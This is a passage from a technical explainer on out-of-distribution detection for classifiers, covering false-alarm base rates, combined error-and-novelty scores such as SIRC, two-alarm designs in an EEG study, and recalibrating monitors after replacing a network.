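Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD. It accepts 95% of ID inputs and has an FPR95 of 40%. It flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which produces 495 false alarms. It catches 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and misses 40. Only 60 of its 555 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

A better detector helps less than one might expect, because it raises the same 495 false alarms at this threshold.

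| Monitor | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of ID, FPR95 of 40% | 495 | 60 | 11% |
| Accepts 95% of ID, FPR95 of 10% | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| Accepts 95% of ID, misses nothing | 495 | 100 | 17% |
| Accepts 99% of ID, catches half of OOD | 99 | 50 | 34% |

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD and the monitor catches a share d of them, then

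share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

When OOD inputs are rare, the false-alarm rate α matters most. If someone spends two minutes on each alarm, 555 alarms a day take more than 18 hours, so the team may have to use the stricter rule in the last row and miss more OOD inputs. Standard benchmarks report results at 95% acceptance, which may be far from the threshold a team can use, so the team should measure detection at its own threshold.

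The number of alarms doesn't reliably show how many OOD inputs are arriving. Here, OOD inputs add only about 55 alarms a day, raising the total from about 500 to 555. But with 999 held-out inputs, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone has a standard deviation of about 70 alarms a day. To find out whether OOD inputs are present, someone has to look at a random sample of the alarms.

### Combining an error score with a novelty score

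A team that wants to reject both errors and OOD inputs can merge two scores into one. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ is a score that detects errors, such as MSP, and S₁ᵐᵃˣ is its maximum, which is 1 for MSP. S₂ is a novelty score, such as the negative residual length. The monitor accepts inputs with a high C. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean S₂ of ID data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation, so the method needs no OOD examples.

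The first bracket is the network's uncertainty about its answer, and the second multiplies that uncertainty by more when the features look unusual. For an input with an MSP of 0.9 and a novelty score that is average for ID data, the multiplier is 1.05 and C is −0.105. If the novelty score is five standard deviations below average, the multiplier is 8.4 and C is −0.84, the same as for an input with an MSP of 0.2 and an average novelty score.

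Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images. The table shows the percentage of other images that were also accepted. The third column is the average over nine OOD datasets, including the two in the last columns.

| Score | Misclassified ID | OOD average | Similar ImageNet classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
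| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 29.1% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 0.3% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% |

SIRC accepted fewer OOD images than MSP without accepting more errors, while energy and ViM accepted many more errors. But SIRC's average gain shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.6 without the noise dataset, and SIRC shows no gain on the similar ImageNet classes.

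A detector can do better on ordinary OOD tests by accepting misclassified ID images. Xia and Bouganis found that energy's advantage over MSP in these tests came mainly from scoring such images more like correctly classified ones. This reduces false alarms on ID images, but it doesn't help a team that wants to reject the misclassified ones.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out what the best combination would be if the team knew everything about both distributions:

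s(x) = r(x) + c × p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

The monitor rejects inputs with a high s, where r(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about an ID input and c increases with the penalty for accepting an OOD input. SIRC multiplies its two parts instead of adding them, so it is not optimal in this ideal case, although Franc and colleagues confirmed that it works well in practice. They also proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule for all distributions from ID data alone. Their method estimates the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs. A team could collect this mixture by recording the inputs its deployed system receives.

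The best rule also depends on the application. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule that depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, how many rejections the team can handle and what share of inputs is ID. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, MSP alone was best when classification errors were the main source of harm, and the other scores improved relative to it as OOD inputs became more common or more harmful.

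### When to keep two alarms

SIRC has difficulty with confident answers to unfamiliar inputs because it multiplies the network's doubt (1 − MSP) by a factor based on the novelty score. At an MSP of 0.999, the novelty score would have to be about 7.6 standard deviations below average to bring C down to −0.105, the value for an ordinary-looking input with an MSP of 0.9. A separate novelty alarm would flag the input whatever its MSP.

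Two alarms are also better when errors and unfamiliar inputs call for different actions, but together they can raise more false alarms than either would alone. If each flags 5% of ID inputs, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how many inputs both flag, so the team should measure the combined rate on held-out data.

Li, Sha and colleagues compared monitors using one score with monitors using two on a CIFAR-100 network. Adding GRAM to MSP raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, the best addition, nearest neighbours, raised F1 only from 67.4 to 67.7. They chose the thresholds on the test data, where adding a second score can never lower the best F1, so the gain in deployment would probably be smaller. With thresholds tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on MNIST, MSP and ReAct together reached an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for MSP alone and 24.9 for ReAct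 alone.

The case for two alarms was much stronger in a medical application. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a classifier to label brain recordings as normal or abnormal, using hospital data from more than 2,300 people. They created OOD recordings by imitating equipment and processing mistakes, such as swapping electrodes or using the wrong sampling rate. These recordings still belong to the two known classes, so they are OOD only under the broad definition.

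MSP was close to chance on most of the 15 alterations. SITN detects novelty by training a separate generative model to turn ordinary recordings into random noise and checking whether a new recording produces noise of the expected kind. Its AUROC ranged from 60.4% to 99.8%. At the most severe sampling error, MSP had an AUROC of 38.3% and SITN had 98.9%.

Bomatter and Gouk then let the classifier answer only if a recording set off neither alarm. They used ID data alone to set the SITN threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and rejected answers whose calibrated probability of being right was below 60%. The mixed test set contained each recording both in its original form and with the severe sampling error.

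| Alarms | Original recordings: answered | Accuracy | Mixed recordings: answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN rejected nearly all the altered recordings but did little to remove ordinary errors. MSP was better at removing ordinary errors, but it accepted altered recordings slightly more often than originals. SITN flagged 1.5% of the original recordings instead of the intended 1%.

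Half the recordings in the mixed test were altered, which exaggerates the novelty alarm's benefit for a hospital where such recording errors are rare. The classifier was right on about 54.5% of altered recordings, so if they made up only 1% of the total, overall accuracy would fall from 80.5% to about 80.2%. The alarm would matter most when someone misconfigures a machine and all of its recordings are wrong in the same way.

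### Replacing the network

A new network needs a new monitor, even if the score and the training data stay the same. The old class means, stored neighbours and subspaces describe positions in the old network's feature space, which have no meaning in the new one. The team has to refit all of them by running the training inputs through the new network. It also has to recompute the threshold for every score and, if it uses SIRC, the parameters a and b.

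If a new network is generally less confident than the old one, for example because it was trained with softened labels, keeping the old confidence threshold will cause more false alarms. If the new network is more confident, the monitor will raise fewer alarms, which is easy to mistake for an improvement.

Recomputing the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. The quantile rule gives a 5% false-alarm rate for any score, even one that assigns random numbers to inputs. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the new network raises the FPR95 from 40% to 60%. The monitor now catches 40 OOD inputs a day instead of 60, and total alarms fall from 555 to 535. The daily number of false alarms already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 22, so the loss of a third of the detections would be hard to notice from the daily total.

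Only the OOD tests can reveal such a loss, which can be extreme. The table shows the share of synthetic images accepted by two pretrained networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, with each threshold set to accept 95% of ID images.

| Images | Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | Vision transformer, MSP | ConvNeXt, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
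| White | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grey | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a team replaced the transformer with the ConvNeXt and kept the Mahalanobis distance, its monitor would go from rejecting every blank image to accepting every one, with no change in its false-alarm rate.

Out-of-distribution detection can get worse even when a new network is more accurate. In Li, Sha and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, a training recipe called SURE raised accuracy from 77.3% to 80.6%. With MSP as the only score, F1 rose from 67.4 to 68.1 on near-OOD data but fell from 57.0 to 53.1 on far-OOD data. Their revised recipe, SURE+, reached 81.7% accuracy and improved F1 on both, to 70.7 and 61.4. After replacing the network, the team should therefore test several scores again, because measuring neural collapse is not yet a reliable way to choose one.

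Live inputs can supplement these tests, but checking accepted inputs at random is slow. In the original example, 40 of the 9,445 accepted inputs are OOD, so someone would have to check about 2,400 to find ten. It is more efficient to run the old and new networks side by side for a while and check the inputs that only the old monitor flags. Many will be false alarms, but the new monitor would miss any that are OOD.

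If the novelty alarm has its own model, as in the EEG study, replacing the classifier doesn't change that alarm or its threshold. The team only has to recalibrate the error alarm and check the two alarms together. The drawback is that the team has to train and run a second model.
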